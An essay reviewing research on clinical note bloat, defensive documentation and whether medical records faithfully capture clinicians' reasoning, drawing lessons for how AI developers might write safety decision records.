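# Defensive documentation and note bloat in medicine, and what they predict for AI safety records

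## Clinical notes and AI safety records: what each is for

A clinical note is the entry that a doctor, nurse or other clinician writes in a patient's record about one encounter. It covers what the patient reported, what the clinician found, what the clinician thinks is wrong and what will happen next. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* (Rodríguez-Fernández, Loeb and Hier, 2022) reports that the volume of this writing has grown for two decades in the United States. Doctors call the result note bloat, meaning the lengthening of notes with repeated or clinically unhelpful text. A related complaint is defensive documentation, which means adding, wording or omitting text mainly to protect the author from blame.

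Companies that build advanced AI models now write documents that serve a purpose similar to that of clinical notes. Before a company releases a model, someone has to judge that the release is safe enough, and the company writes down why. People who took no part in the decision must then judge it from the document. Doctors have long worked under the same arrangement, and researchers have studied how their notes have changed.

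### What a note contains

Clinicians commonly write under four headings, subjective, objective, assessment and plan, which give the format its name, SOAP. The subjective part holds the patient's own account and the objective part holds measurements and examination findings. The assessment is the clinician's interpretation. For a new problem it should be a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the trouble, and *Outpatient SOAP Notes*, a university textbook chapter, asks students for at least two or three reasonable candidates. The plan sets out what the clinician will do. Here is an invented note about a returning patient with a cough:

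> Subjective: 52-year-old woman. Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night. No fever, weight loss, breathlessness or blood. Never smoked. Started lisinopril for high blood pressure five weeks ago.
>
> Objective: Temperature 36.8 °C, blood pressure 134/82, oxygen saturation 98%. Chest clear.
>
> Assessment: Cough from lisinopril most likely, given the timing. Lingering viral cough possible. Asthma less likely, with no wheeze or history of it.
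>
> Plan: Stop lisinopril, start losartan. Considered a chest X-ray today to look for a tumor, but held off because she never smoked, her chest is clear and lisinopril is a likelier cause. X-ray if the cough persists at four weeks.

Most of this note is fact. The reasoning takes up the assessment and two short sentences of the plan, and a doctor in a hurry could leave it all out without changing the patient's treatment that day. "Cough. Stop lisinopril, start losartan" would produce the same prescription, but a later reader couldn't tell from it that the doctor had thought about a tumor, or why the X-ray could wait.

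### Weed's problem-oriented record

The format goes back to Lawrence Weed, an American physician and biochemist. According to *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024), Weed was teaching at Yale in the 1950s when he became alarmed at how haphazardly his residents collected and recorded information about patients. He set out a remedy in papers in the 1960s, the best known of which is *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* (Weed, 1968).

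Weed explained the idea most vividly in a 1971 lecture at Emory University, transcribed in HIStalk's *Larry Weed Internal Medicine Grand Rounds Transcript* (2022). That morning he had picked a chart from the hospital's clinic, and he went through it with the audience. The first workup listed two problems, a stroke and severe anxiety. Further on were hip X-rays, a run of daily blood chemistry, a urinary infection and a diagnosis of lung disease, and he estimated that the woman had at least ten problems. He could not tell whether the brain scan had been ordered because of the stroke, a possible bleed or a possible tumor. Weed blamed the chart's arrangement, which he called source-oriented. The hospital filed laboratory results together and X-rays together, so nothing connected a test to the reason for ordering it.

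His problem-oriented record had four parts. Staff would collect a defined set of information from every patient. The doctor would use it to draw up a numbered list of problems, kept current at the front of the chart. Each problem would have its own plan, and doctors would have to attach every order to a problem. Each progress note would carry the numbers of the problems it dealt with and give the patient's point of view, the objective data, a quick interpretation and the next step, a sequence known as SOAP.

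Weed had strict rules about where doctors should record their reasoning. The problem list could include only what the doctor was sure of, even if that was only an abnormal electrocardiogram. "Rule out diabetes" did not belong on the list, because once the test came back normal, everyone forgot the symptom that had prompted it. Suspicions went in the plan, next to the tests that would settle them. Students today put the differential diagnosis in the assessment instead, but notes still have a fixed place for the doctor's thinking.

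He wanted all this so that a stranger could audit the care, since nobody could judge an order without knowing what it was for. He also objected to notes written long after the event. Of a doctor who wrote up all his progress notes on a Sunday morning, he said, "That's fiction, it's not science." The method spread fast. According to *Problem-oriented documentation*, a paper on a modern software version of Weed's record, 73% of US medical schools taught some form of the record by 1973.

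The lecture also gives reason to doubt that older notes were better reasoned. Frayha (2025), in *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes*, argues that handwritten notes were short by necessity, and that their brevity reflected the discernment of practitioners who had to choose what mattered. Perhaps it often did. But Weed could not find the reasons in the terse notes of a paper chart. He chose that one chart to support his argument, so it cannot show how common the fault was. It does show that a short old note was not necessarily well reasoned, and anyone who claims that medical records lost their reasoning has to establish that they once had it.

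### Who reads a note

The clinician who wrote a note is often the first to need it, weeks later and after seeing many other patients. Colleagues use it too, including the nurse who gives the drug, the specialist and the doctor covering at night. Patients have always had an interest in what the note contains, and since April 2021 a federal rule under the 21st Century Cures Act has given them quick access to it. Insurers read notes to check that a service took place and was necessary. Frayha adds quality-monitoring organizations, hospitals' own risk managers and malpractice lawyers to the list of readers. Courts may also read notes in malpractice cases.

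These readers want different things from the same words. The colleague who sees the woman in four weeks needs the three sentences about the X-ray to know when to order it and why nobody has done so yet. The patient may open her record that evening and learn that her doctor was considering cancer. An insurer's reviewer can skip the sentences, since there is no X-ray to pay for. If a tumor does turn up a year later, the patient's lawyer will quote them to show that the doctor thought of cancer and did nothing, and the doctor's lawyer will quote them to show that the doctor weighed the possibility with care. The doctor has to choose the wording without knowing which of these readers will matter most.

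For *Quality of outpatient clinical notes* (2012), Hanson, Stephens and colleagues asked 61 clinicians, 52 nurses and other support staff, 31 patients and 19 administrators what makes a note good. They held focus groups and interviews between 2009 and 2011 at six facilities of the US military health system. All four groups brought up both brevity and sufficient information, two wishes that are in tension. All four also wanted the note to explain the clinician's thinking. Only clinicians and administrators cared whether a note translated easily into billing codes, and only patients asked for their problems to be listed in order of priority.

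So doctors were not the only group that wanted reasoning in the notes. The method could show which topics each group raised, but not what a group would give up to get what it wanted, and no malpractice lawyers took part. Hanson and colleagues themselves warn that a high-quality note for billing or legal purposes may be a poor one for communication between physicians. Wise sees a similar tension between the needs of colleagues and patients, and suggests separate plain-language summaries for patients, but concedes that somebody would have to write them.

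### Payment by the element

Two US policies changed the conditions under which clinicians write notes. The earlier one concerns Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people 65 and older. Medicare pays for a visit according to its level, and the *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* set out what a note had to contain to support each level. The level depended mainly on the history, the examination and the medical decision making, and the first two were judged largely by counting the items documented.

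The review of systems shows how the counting worked. It is a list of symptoms that the clinician collects by asking about one part of the body after another. The guidelines list fourteen systems, including the eyes, the skin, the heart and circulation, and "constitutional" symptoms such as fever and weight loss. A review that covered only the system related to the complaint counted as "problem pertinent", one that covered two to nine systems counted as "extended", and one that covered at least ten counted as "complete".

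The invented note partly satisfies these rules. It gives the cough's duration, quality, timing and context, and four elements were enough for an extended history of the present illness. Its mentions of high blood pressure and smoking meet the requirement for past and social history in a returning patient. But its symptom questions cover only two systems, constitutional and respiratory. For the highest type of history, the doctor would have to review eight more, though few of the answers would be relevant to a dry cough. The doctor would then have to list the answers or add a line saying that all other systems were negative.

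The guidelines required doctors to document the review of systems, but not to write out their reasoning. They did reward difficult decisions, since the level of decision making rose with the number of possible diagnoses, the amount of data and the risk to the patient. If the note gave no rationale for a test, the rationale "should be easily inferred". The doctor could state the assessment or leave it implied in the treatment decisions. Because the measure of data was based on tests the doctor ordered or reviewed, the X-ray that the doctor considered and declined would have added nothing to it.

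The guidelines never required long notes as such. They let patients fill in the symptom review on a form, and they let doctors refer back to an earlier review instead of writing it again. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues nonetheless write that since 1995, US doctors have earned more for bulkier notes.

Medicare dropped the counting for office visits in January 2021 and extended the change to hospital visits in 2023. For most visits, the level now depends on either medical decision making or time spent. *Evaluation & Management Services*, the current guidance from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, states that history and examination "no longer affect visit level selection". It also lists the rationale for ordering tests among the things to document. These dates allow a comparison of notes before and after the incentive changed.

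### Payment for software

The second policy was the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, or HITECH Act, which became law in February 2009 as part of that year's economic stimulus. It paid for electronic health records, the software in which clinicians write, store and read patient records. According to the Congressional Research Service's April 2009 report *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*, Medicare would pay doctors and hospitals from 2011 to adopt and use certified systems, then phase out the payments and penalize those still not using them. At the time, only about 5% of physicians had a fully functional system.

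Adoption of electronic records followed quickly. *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026) gives official adoption rates for hospitals of 9% in 2008, 76% in 2014 and over 99% in 2024. Among office-based physicians, adoption rose from 17% in 2008 to 91% in 2024. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since the Congressional Budget Office had expected 45% of hospitals to adopt by 2019 without the act. Still, the timing suggests that the payments sped up adoption. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports a study in which annual growth in adoption at eligible hospitals rose from 3.2% before the payments to 14.2% once they began.

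Electronic records changed the note mainly by making text easier to add. On paper, every additional line took time to write. In an electronic record, a clinician can start from a template, a pre-built note with default wording and fields that fill automatically from stored data, or copy text from an earlier note with a few keystrokes. When this software arrived, Medicare still paid according to the elements documented in the note, and clinicians could now add those elements with very little effort.

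### Safety decision records

A safety decision record is a document in which an AI developer states why it judged a model safe enough to train further, use internally or release. The most important developers here are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and laws such as California's SB 53 now require some disclosure from them. Outsiders such as regulators, auditors and independent researchers usually cannot repeat the decision and may have no access to the evidence behind it. A list of tests that the model passed would show what the company measured, but not which result decided the question, which one worried the staff, or whether they considered a delay and rejected it. Outsiders need to know those things to judge whether the same argument will hold for a stronger model and, after an accident, to find out whether the company overlooked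 the danger or saw it and accepted it. In the invented note, the sentences about the X-ray provide this kind of information, and they are the ones a busy or nervous author could most easily leave out.

Like clinical notes, safety decision records will have readers with conflicting needs, including regulators, courts, customers and the company's own engineers. Clinical notes may have lost reasoning under outside pressure. Whether we should expect the same of AI developers' records depends on whether that loss really happened, which pressures caused it, and whether those pressures affect a company that makes a few large decisions a year in the same way as a doctor who makes dozens of small ones a day.

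## What makes a record faithful to the judgment behind it

Researchers studying whether clinical notes have lost their reasoning have looked for different things in them. A record is complete if it includes everything relevant that happened, and accurate if the events it describes took place. It contains written reasoning if it gives grounds for the decision. It is faithful if a later reader can recover from it the considerations that determined the decision, including doubts and rejected options.

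A good note usually has all four properties, but a record can have some without the others, as the invented visit for a cough shows. Suppose the doctor thinks about a tumor but never mentions it aloud. A word-for-word transcript would be a complete and accurate account of what happened in the room, but it would contain nothing about why the X-ray could wait. The bare note "Cough. Stop lisinopril, start losartan" is also accurate, but it is neither complete nor reasoned.

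Now suppose the doctor put off the X-ray because the radiology department had closed for the day, and then wrote that it could wait because the patient never smoked and her chest was clear. Both facts are true and make a reasonable case for waiting, but they weren't why the doctor waited. A colleague who relied on the note would wrongly conclude that the doctor would have made the same choice if the department had been open.

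A note can also be faithful but inaccurate. The doctor might give the real reasons for waiting but, further up, leave in a line saying the ears were normal when nobody had examined them. Some faithful notes contain no written reasoning. From "Strep test positive, penicillin", any doctor can see why the patient got the drug. Medicare's 1995 guidelines let doctors leave out a rationale that a reader could easily infer, which makes sense in such cases. It makes less sense for the X-ray that the doctor decided against, because a reader cannot infer why the doctor skipped a test that the note never mentions.

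### Notes checked against recordings

Completeness and accuracy are the easiest of these properties to study, because a researcher can record a visit and compare the recording with the note. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) did this in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*. They studied emergency residents, who are licensed doctors still training in their specialty, at two US teaching hospitals. They told the residents they were running a time-and-motion study, since doctors who knew the real purpose might have written more careful notes. Two audio recorders ran in the examination room while a trained observer, usually an undergraduate, ticked off each part of the physical examination on a checklist. Of the twelve residents who took part, three withdrew over privacy when the researchers revealed what they had been measuring, which left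 nine residents and 180 visits.

The typical note covered 14 body systems in its review of symptoms, the most that Medicare's list allows, but the typical recording supported only five. Across all the notes, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the symptom systems. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the systems recorded as examined, counting only those whose entries described something an observer could see. The researchers scored symptoms in the doctors' favor. If a symptom could belong to more than one system, they assigned it so as to raise the number of systems discussed and lower the number documented.

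One sentence accounts for much of the shortfall in the symptom review. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers took as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that sentence, the confirmed share rises to 54.2%. Doctors who used it had discussed a median of five systems with the patient, only slightly more than the four discussed by doctors who listed every system individually.

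Unsupported entries were most common for examinations less relevant to the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, the observers could not confirm 3 of 55 relevant examinations, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. For patients with chest pain or breathlessness, they could not confirm 4 of 38 heart and lung examinations, compared with 22 of 26 ear, nose and throat examinations. So the headline figures do not mean that doctors invented half of what they wrote about the patient's actual problem. Some of the unsupported examinations may have taken place, since an undergraduate observer can miss what a doctor checks in passing. The study also covered only nine trainees from one residency program, who cannot represent the whole profession.

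Still, the padding does some damage to the reasoning. A negative finding is evidence in a differential diagnosis, but "no weight loss" counts against cancer only if someone asked about weight. A reader who knows that many of the negatives in a note were never checked cannot tell which ones to trust, or which ones the doctor relied on.

Doctors in ordinary clinics also leave things out of their notes and add things that are false. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, S. J. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) sent trained actors to 36 physicians, who did not know which patients were actors, and made concealed audio recordings of 105 visits. They found 455 omissions and 181 false entries in the notes, or about four and nearly two per visit. This description of the study comes from *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, by Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues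 (2024), whose lead author is a different Weiner. The 2024 team filmed 49 visits by real patients to 11 clinicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and two reviewers compared each note with a transcript of the visit.

Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that the reviewers could not find in the transcript. This material could still be accurate, because a transcript doesn't capture a silent examination, but Weiner and colleagues write that they would have expected to find it there. They suspect that templates contributed. When the clinician brought up a psychosocial issue, 92% of notes included it, compared with 45% when the patient did.

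The same reviewers, who had access to the transcripts, also rated the notes from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Five of the seven averages were above 4, while accuracy averaged 4.0 and thoroughness 3.7. Notes seem able to score well overall even with a good deal of unverifiable content, and qualities such as organization and comprehensibility do not depend on whether the content is true. The quality closest to reasoning, which the rating scale calls "synthesized", averaged 4.1, and 45 of the 49 notes ended with an assessment and plan. But only one note included the status or severity of every condition it assessed, and 19 included it for none. A later reader of those 19 notes would see the diagnosis but not how worried the clinician was about it.

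### When someone else writes the note

In clinics, the person who decides usually writes the note, but on hospital ward rounds a senior doctor often decides and the most junior one writes. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 bedside discussions on surgical rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared them with the notes, which were mostly written by interns (doctors in their first year after medical school). The researchers divided each discussion into points, which an experienced clinician graded by importance. A major point, such as a change of diet or a booking for surgery, was one that would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge if left out of the note. A minor point was relevant to care, but leaving it out would do little or no harm.

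The interns recorded 67.6% of the major points correctly, left out 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. (The abstract gives 32.4% as the share omitted, but that includes the points they got wrong.) They recorded 55% of the minor points correctly and left out 40.6%.

The researchers' example of a minor point is discussion of how the team reached a decision, as opposed to the decision itself. They did not report that kind of discussion separately, so the 55% figure does not measure how often notes recorded reasoning. Their definition of a minor point may be more informative than that figure. A panel of surgeons, junior doctors, academics, scientists and lay people agreed on the definition before the study began, and under it a note can omit the reasoning with little or no harm to the patient. That is often true for the next day's care, because the nurse needs to know that a tube is coming out but seldom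 needs to know why. It is less true for a doctor who has to revisit the decision after the patient's condition changes.

Recording the reason for a decision can also help readers notice when the decision was recorded wrongly. In one discussion, a surgeon wanted to remove a urinary drain because every line into the body is an infection risk, but the intern wrote that the catheter and drain would stay in. If the intern had also written down the reason, the next reader could have seen that it contradicted the instruction.

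The share of major points that interns recorded accurately ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%. Neither the intern's time in the job nor the seniority of the doctor leading the round made a detectable difference. Treloar and colleagues point out that consultants may not realize how much of what they say never reaches the notes. The same can happen wherever one person makes a decision and another records it.

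Long before most doctors had electronic records, they recorded actions and numbers fairly well but conversations badly. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed studies, published between 1975 and 2000, that compared records with direct observation. In a 1994 study of British family doctors, the records showed 83% of the blood pressure measurements captured on tape, but only 31% of the advice about smoking and 29% of the advice about alcohol. In a 1998 study of 138 American family doctors, the records contained 92% of the laboratory tests and 8% of the advice about diet. This is another reason to doubt that notes were once full of reasoning, though doctors may have recorded their explanations of decisions more carefully than their advice.

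### Scoring the reasoning on the page

Other researchers measure how much reasoning a note contains, without examining the visit itself. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) presents a widely usable method, a rubric called Revised-IDEA. It scores the assessment in an admission note, which a doctor writes when a patient enters the hospital, on four elements for a maximum of 10 points.

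| Element | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical terms or concepts |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | More than one specific diagnosis, explicitly ranked |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | At least two objective data points in its support |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | At least two objective data points about at least one alternative |

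The researchers scored 252 notes that 30 trainees had written in New York between 2014 and 2017. Three raters who scored the same 50 notes agreed closely. A panel of four physicians set the threshold for high quality at 6 points, which 134 notes (53%) reached. The trainees were good at summaries, averaging 3.37 out of 4. They recorded their reasoning about rejected diagnoses least, averaging 0.49 out of 2 for explaining the alternatives, compared with 0.88 for explaining the leading diagnosis and about 1 for the differential diagnosis.

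A note can also count as high quality without explaining why its first diagnosis is more likely than its second, because a perfect summary (4 points) and a ranked list of diagnoses (2 points) are enough to reach the threshold.

Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, used part of the rubric to train software that scores notes automatically. They dropped the summary and merged the two explanation scores into one, from 0 to 2. Clinicians also scored the notes by hand. Among residents' notes from the second half of 2023, they gave the top score for explaining the reasoning to 40% of 155 notes from a New York hospital system and 46.7% of 92 from one in Cincinnati. For the differential diagnosis, they gave the top score to 34.8% of the New York notes and 47.8% of the Cincinnati notes, and a zero to more than a third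 of the New York notes.

This evidence cannot establish whether written reasoning is in decline. Among notes from 2020 and 2021 at the same institutions, 53.1% in New York and 40.7% in Cincinnati got the top explanation score, so the later share was lower in one city and higher in the other. The researchers collected these notes to build and test software, and a single rater scored most of them. The 2021 paper refers to a decline since electronic records arrived, but all of its notes came from an electronic record.

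Inexperience may partly explain the low scores, since trainees wrote all these notes, but it is probably not the only cause. *Documentation of Clinical Reasoning in Admission Notes of Hospitalists* applied a different rubric to 285 notes by 120 hospitalists, doctors who specialize in treating hospital patients, and the average score was 6.4 out of 14.

A rubric of this kind is meant to measure only whether reasoning is present. The raters in the 2021 study did not have the full medical chart, and they judged whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was correct. They were even less able to tell whether the doctor had used that reasoning.

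The invented cough note shows how a rubric can miss an important omission. Its assessment ranks three diagnoses and gives two facts against asthma, the absence of wheezing and of any history of it. A rater would probably give those facts full marks for explaining an alternative, because the rubric requires an explanation of only one. The score would stay the same if the sentence about the tumor and the X-ray were deleted, even though it contains what a colleague would most want to know about four weeks later.

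### Judgment that nobody said aloud

Neither a recording of the visit nor a rubric that scores the note can capture what a doctor thought but never said or wrote. If a doctor considers a tumor but doesn't mention it aloud or in the note, the note will still match the recording.

A recording of a consultation can also be a worse guide to the doctor's judgment than the written record. A 1975 study in the review by Hrisos and colleagues compared three pediatricians' records with audio recordings of 51 consultations. When the checklist found no diagnosis on the tape, 91% of the records still contained one. The doctors had probably reached these diagnoses without saying them aloud, though the method would count them as false entries. Recordings can also miss much of what happens. In the only study in the review that checked its own recording method, video captured a median of 48% of the content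 of the consultation.

Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the clinicians' experience of writing the notes, and could not tell whether the clinicians knew that their notes differed from what had been said. They suggest that future researchers interview clinicians about this. The think-aloud method used in *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency* goes further. Residents voiced their thoughts during real patient encounters, and the researchers then used the transcripts to question them about their reasons. Comparing such transcripts with the same doctors' notes would come closer to measuring faithfulness than anything in the recording studies, none of which attempted it.

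A record can be faithful to a doctor's judgment only as far as the doctor knows the reasons for it, and doctors may not always know them. *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records* (2025) notes that diagnostic reasoning becomes automatic with experience, so doctors are less conscious of it. They might therefore be least able to write down their most expert judgments.

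### Whether written reasons are the real ones

A sceptic could go further and argue that people decide first and construct their reasons afterwards. On that view, even an honest author cannot write a faithful record, and adding more reasoning to a note only makes the story more elaborate.

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, put something close to this to the test with 35 family doctors around Plymouth, England. On a computer, each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and marked how likely they would be to prescribe a drug to lower it, from 0% to 100%. Each case gave 13 facts, among them cholesterol level, age, smoking, diabetes and family history of heart disease. The researchers had generated the facts at random, so that they varied almost independently of one another. They then fitted an equation to each doctor's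 answers:

rating = a + b₁ × (cholesterol) + b₂ × (age) + … + b₁₃ × (personality)

Each weight b measures how far one fact moved that doctor's rating when the other facts stayed the same. Right after the task, the researchers asked the doctors how much each fact had counted and compared their answers with the weights.

All 34 doctors who gave interviews said that a higher cholesterol level had made them more likely to prescribe, and the equations showed a statistically significant effect for 31 of 33. For family history, 31 doctors said that it had made them more likely to prescribe, but the effect was significant for only seven. For evidence of hardened arteries, the numbers were 28 and six. Doctors were usually right when they said that they had ignored a fact, but less reliable when they said that they had used one.

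A doctor like this could list family history among the reasons for a prescription in good faith. The note would be well reasoned and medically sound, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict how the doctor would treat the next patient.

A related experiment gives more reason to doubt the doctors' own account. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognizing the policy they had stated than the one researchers had calculated from their decisions. Perhaps the doctors came up with part of each stated policy because they were asked for one.

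Written reasons may still have value despite this result. With 130 cases per doctor, a small but real influence could fail to reach statistical significance. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a mismatch between stated and calculated policies can come from the statistics, or from how the researcher drew out the person's account, rather than from poor self-knowledge. For instance, the equation above assumes that a doctor adds up all 13 facts in the same way every time, so it would misdescribe a doctor who looks at cholesterol first and at the rest only in borderline cases.

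Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to remove that fault. Their participants, members of the American public, made 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, each described by nine attributes. The researchers worked out which of several decision methods best fitted each participant's choices. Only 40% of people weighed everything together in the way older studies had assumed. The participants then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between their answers and the calculated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies, where 1 is perfect agreement. People were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices and had a financial incentive to be accurate, which suggests that they were doing more than guessing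 from their own behavior.

So people can often report how they decided. But these participants were choosing homes and movies, they reported soon after choosing, and nobody was going to blame them for their answers. A doctor who writes up a difficult case in the evening, knowing a lawyer may read it, remembers the decision less well and has a stronger motive to make it look better.

Doctors may also find reasons while they are deciding, not only afterwards. Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, asked 20 Swedish family doctors to think aloud as they worked through six cases. Their comments were compatible with the view that deciding is itself a search for reasons or arguments. If so, a doctor who writes down the arguments while still weighing them is recording part of the decision, which may not be true of a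 note written a week later, when the doctor knows the result of the treatment.

How much the sceptic's point matters depends on why someone is reading the record. A reader who wants to know whether a decision was defensible can judge the argument on its merits, whenever the author thought of it. Whether an X-ray could safely wait doesn't depend on whether the radiology department was closed. But a reader who wants to predict the next decision or investigate an accident needs to know which considerations led to the decision, and outsiders who read an AI developer's safety decision record will often need to know this too.

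Readers can never check the reasons directly, but they can compare them with what the author did next. The cough note allows this because it commits the doctor to X-raying the patient if her cough persists at four weeks. If she comes back still coughing and the doctor orders nothing, a colleague has grounds to suspect that smoking history and a clear chest had not decided the matter the first time. The Plymouth results also suggest putting more trust in a note that names the one or two facts that would have changed the decision than in one that lists every relevant risk factor, since doctors tended to claim more considerations than they had used.

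## Defensive documentation: what clinicians add and leave out under legal threat

The doctor who saw the woman with the cough might worry about how the visit would look in court. The doctor could order the chest X-ray at once, even though it could safely wait. This is defensive medicine, which a British court described in 1985 as treatment that doctors "think is legally safe" but may not believe is best for the patient, according to *A Narrative Review of Defensive Medical Practice in Psychiatry* (Hassanally, 2022). Or the doctor could treat the patient exactly as before but write the note differently, which is defensive documentation. The two can occur together, since doctors who order extra tests also want the record to show that they did everything expected of them, as Andrew (2025) observes in *A no-fault approach to medical error*.

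Defensive documentation is hard to tell apart from honest thoroughness because both often lead to the same words, and only the author knows which motive came first. "Never smoked, chest clear" helps the colleague who sees the patient next, and it would also help a defense lawyer. In a newsletter for clinicians, CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals and doctors, distinguishes the two by the question the author asks. A clinician writing for the next clinician asks what information would make the reasoning clear, while a defensive one asks which wording gives the most protection. CRICO accepts that there is nothing wrong with the second question until it becomes the main one.

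An author writing defensively can change a note in three ways, by adding text, hedging, or leaving something out. In the note on the cough visit, the doctor could list fourteen body systems as normal, replace "cough from lisinopril most likely" with "cause unclear, serious disease not excluded", or omit the sentence about the tumor so that no lawyer could quote it.

Omissions are harder to detect than added text or hedging. Readers can see added text and hedges, though they would need to know how sure the doctor was to tell whether a hedge was defensive. But if a doctor considers a tumor and leaves it out of the note, the note looks the same as one by a doctor who never considered it. Researchers who measured defensive writing by note length would miss omissions, or even count them as an improvement because they make notes shorter.

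### What clinicians say they do

Most of the evidence comes from clinicians' own accounts. In *Defensive healthcare practice*, Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024) reviewed the qualitative research on how the threat of lawsuits or complaints affects clinical work. They screened nearly 17,000 records and kept 17 studies. Seven came from the UK and only one from the United States, although American data dominate the quantitative research on defensive medicine. Ten were about childbirth, where an error can injure someone for life and damages can be very large.

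In many surveys, 80% to 90% of clinicians say they practice defensively. The participants in these 17 studies mostly agreed that the habit was common, but they named few defensive treatments apart from caesarean sections. More of them mentioned unnecessary tests and monitoring, and the change they mentioned most often across the studies was writing more. Danish family doctors singled out long lists of negative findings as defensive, and emergency residents in the American recording study wrote the same kind of list.

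Few participants were thinking of a lawsuit of their own. Swiss obstetricians seldom linked their worry about claims to their own experience, and one called defensive medicine a "scarecrow". Every doctor in the Danish study had been involved in a patient complaint, but they thought most complaints were unjustified, and the experience did not seem to have changed their practice much. The fear was stronger among clinicians who expected no support from colleagues or managers. Some were mainly afraid of missing something and harming a patient, and two of the Danish doctors agreed that this fear had nothing to do with complaints.

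Clinicians wrote more because of guidance and performance targets as well as fear. The Danish doctors complained of "limitless, meaningless documentation" that the government required for quality appraisal. In the United States, billing rules may be another reason. Lorenc and colleagues conclude that the evidence casts doubt on the usual account, in which the risk of litigation leads to inappropriate treatment and higher costs. They suspect that clinicians who talk about defensive practice are often expressing wider grievances about bureaucracy and lost autonomy.

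That doubt applies more to treatment than to documentation. Clinicians in several countries and professions gave similar accounts of their documentation, which makes it likely that legal fear adds something to notes, but the accounts don't show how much. The review included only studies that were mainly about litigation or complaints, so the researchers had already raised the subject, and clinicians with strong feelings about it may have been more willing to take part. The accounts also depend on clinicians knowing their own motives. The family doctors in Plymouth often misjudged which facts had influenced their prescribing, and clinicians may be no better at judging how much of a note they wrote with lawyers in mind.

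### New Zealand, where patients can rarely sue

A midwife in New Zealand told the researcher Ruth Surtees that all her documentation was tied up with litigation. "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself," she said. The review by Lorenc and colleagues took the remark from an article that Surtees published in 2010. The article shares its main title with a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Midwifery as Feminist Praxis in Aotearoa/New Zealand* (Surtees, 2003), and both drew on 40 midwives, so the remark probably dates from the thesis interviews in 2000 and 2001.

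By then New Zealand had had no ordinary injury lawsuits for a quarter of a century. In 1974 it introduced a state scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries, including injuries from medical treatment, and in return takes away their right to sue for compensation. The present law, the *Accident Compensation Act 2001*, keeps that bar in section 317(1), which provides that "no person may bring proceedings independently of this Act" for such damages, as quoted in the English judgment *Allen & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*.

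As a narrow exception, patients can still sue for exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer instead of compensating the victim. According to Andrew, they must prove that the conduct was intentional or recklessly indifferent, and few try. Bismark and Paterson, in *No-Fault Compensation in New Zealand*, likewise say that lawsuits are limited to rare cases of reckless conduct. A midwife whose honest mistake injured a baby was therefore very unlikely to have to pay damages.

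A patient could still complain about her to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent official who enforces a code of patients' rights under a 1994 law. Serious cases can go on to a disciplinary tribunal, which can fine clinicians or cancel their registration, and in exceptional cases the police can prosecute for manslaughter. At the time of the interviews, compensation claims also carried a risk, at least for doctors, because until 2005 a patient could obtain compensation by proving medical error, and every finding of error went to the Medical Council. The midwife may have used "litigation" loosely to cover all of this, or she may have thought lawsuits were more likely than they were.

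A New Zealand midwife can also get into trouble for the notes themselves. New Zealand Doctor's *Woman's rights under the Code breached during and after labour and birth* reports that the commissioner's office found a midwife had broken the code by keeping inadequate records of a labour after which the baby died. Scoop's *Midwife Breaches Code In Care Of Woman Experiencing First Labour* reports a similar finding against another midwife. Both decisions came long after Surtees's interviews, but they show how a system without injury suits can still give midwives a reason to write more. Kerkin (2021), a thesis on midwifery records, says that nobody in New Zealand has clearly defined good documentation. A cautious midwife who can be punished for writing too little, and can't find out how much is enough, will write too much.

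So defensive writing can persist even where injury lawsuits have been nearly abolished, as in New Zealand. Lawsuits may still make a difference, since midwives in a country that allows them might write even more. Finding out would require comparing the notes themselves from both kinds of country.

### The missing test of legal risk

Some American states have capped the damages that patients can win, so a researcher could compare how notes changed after a cap with how they changed in states that made no change to their law. If fear of lawsuits lengthens notes, notes should grow more slowly, or shrink, where a cap applies. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

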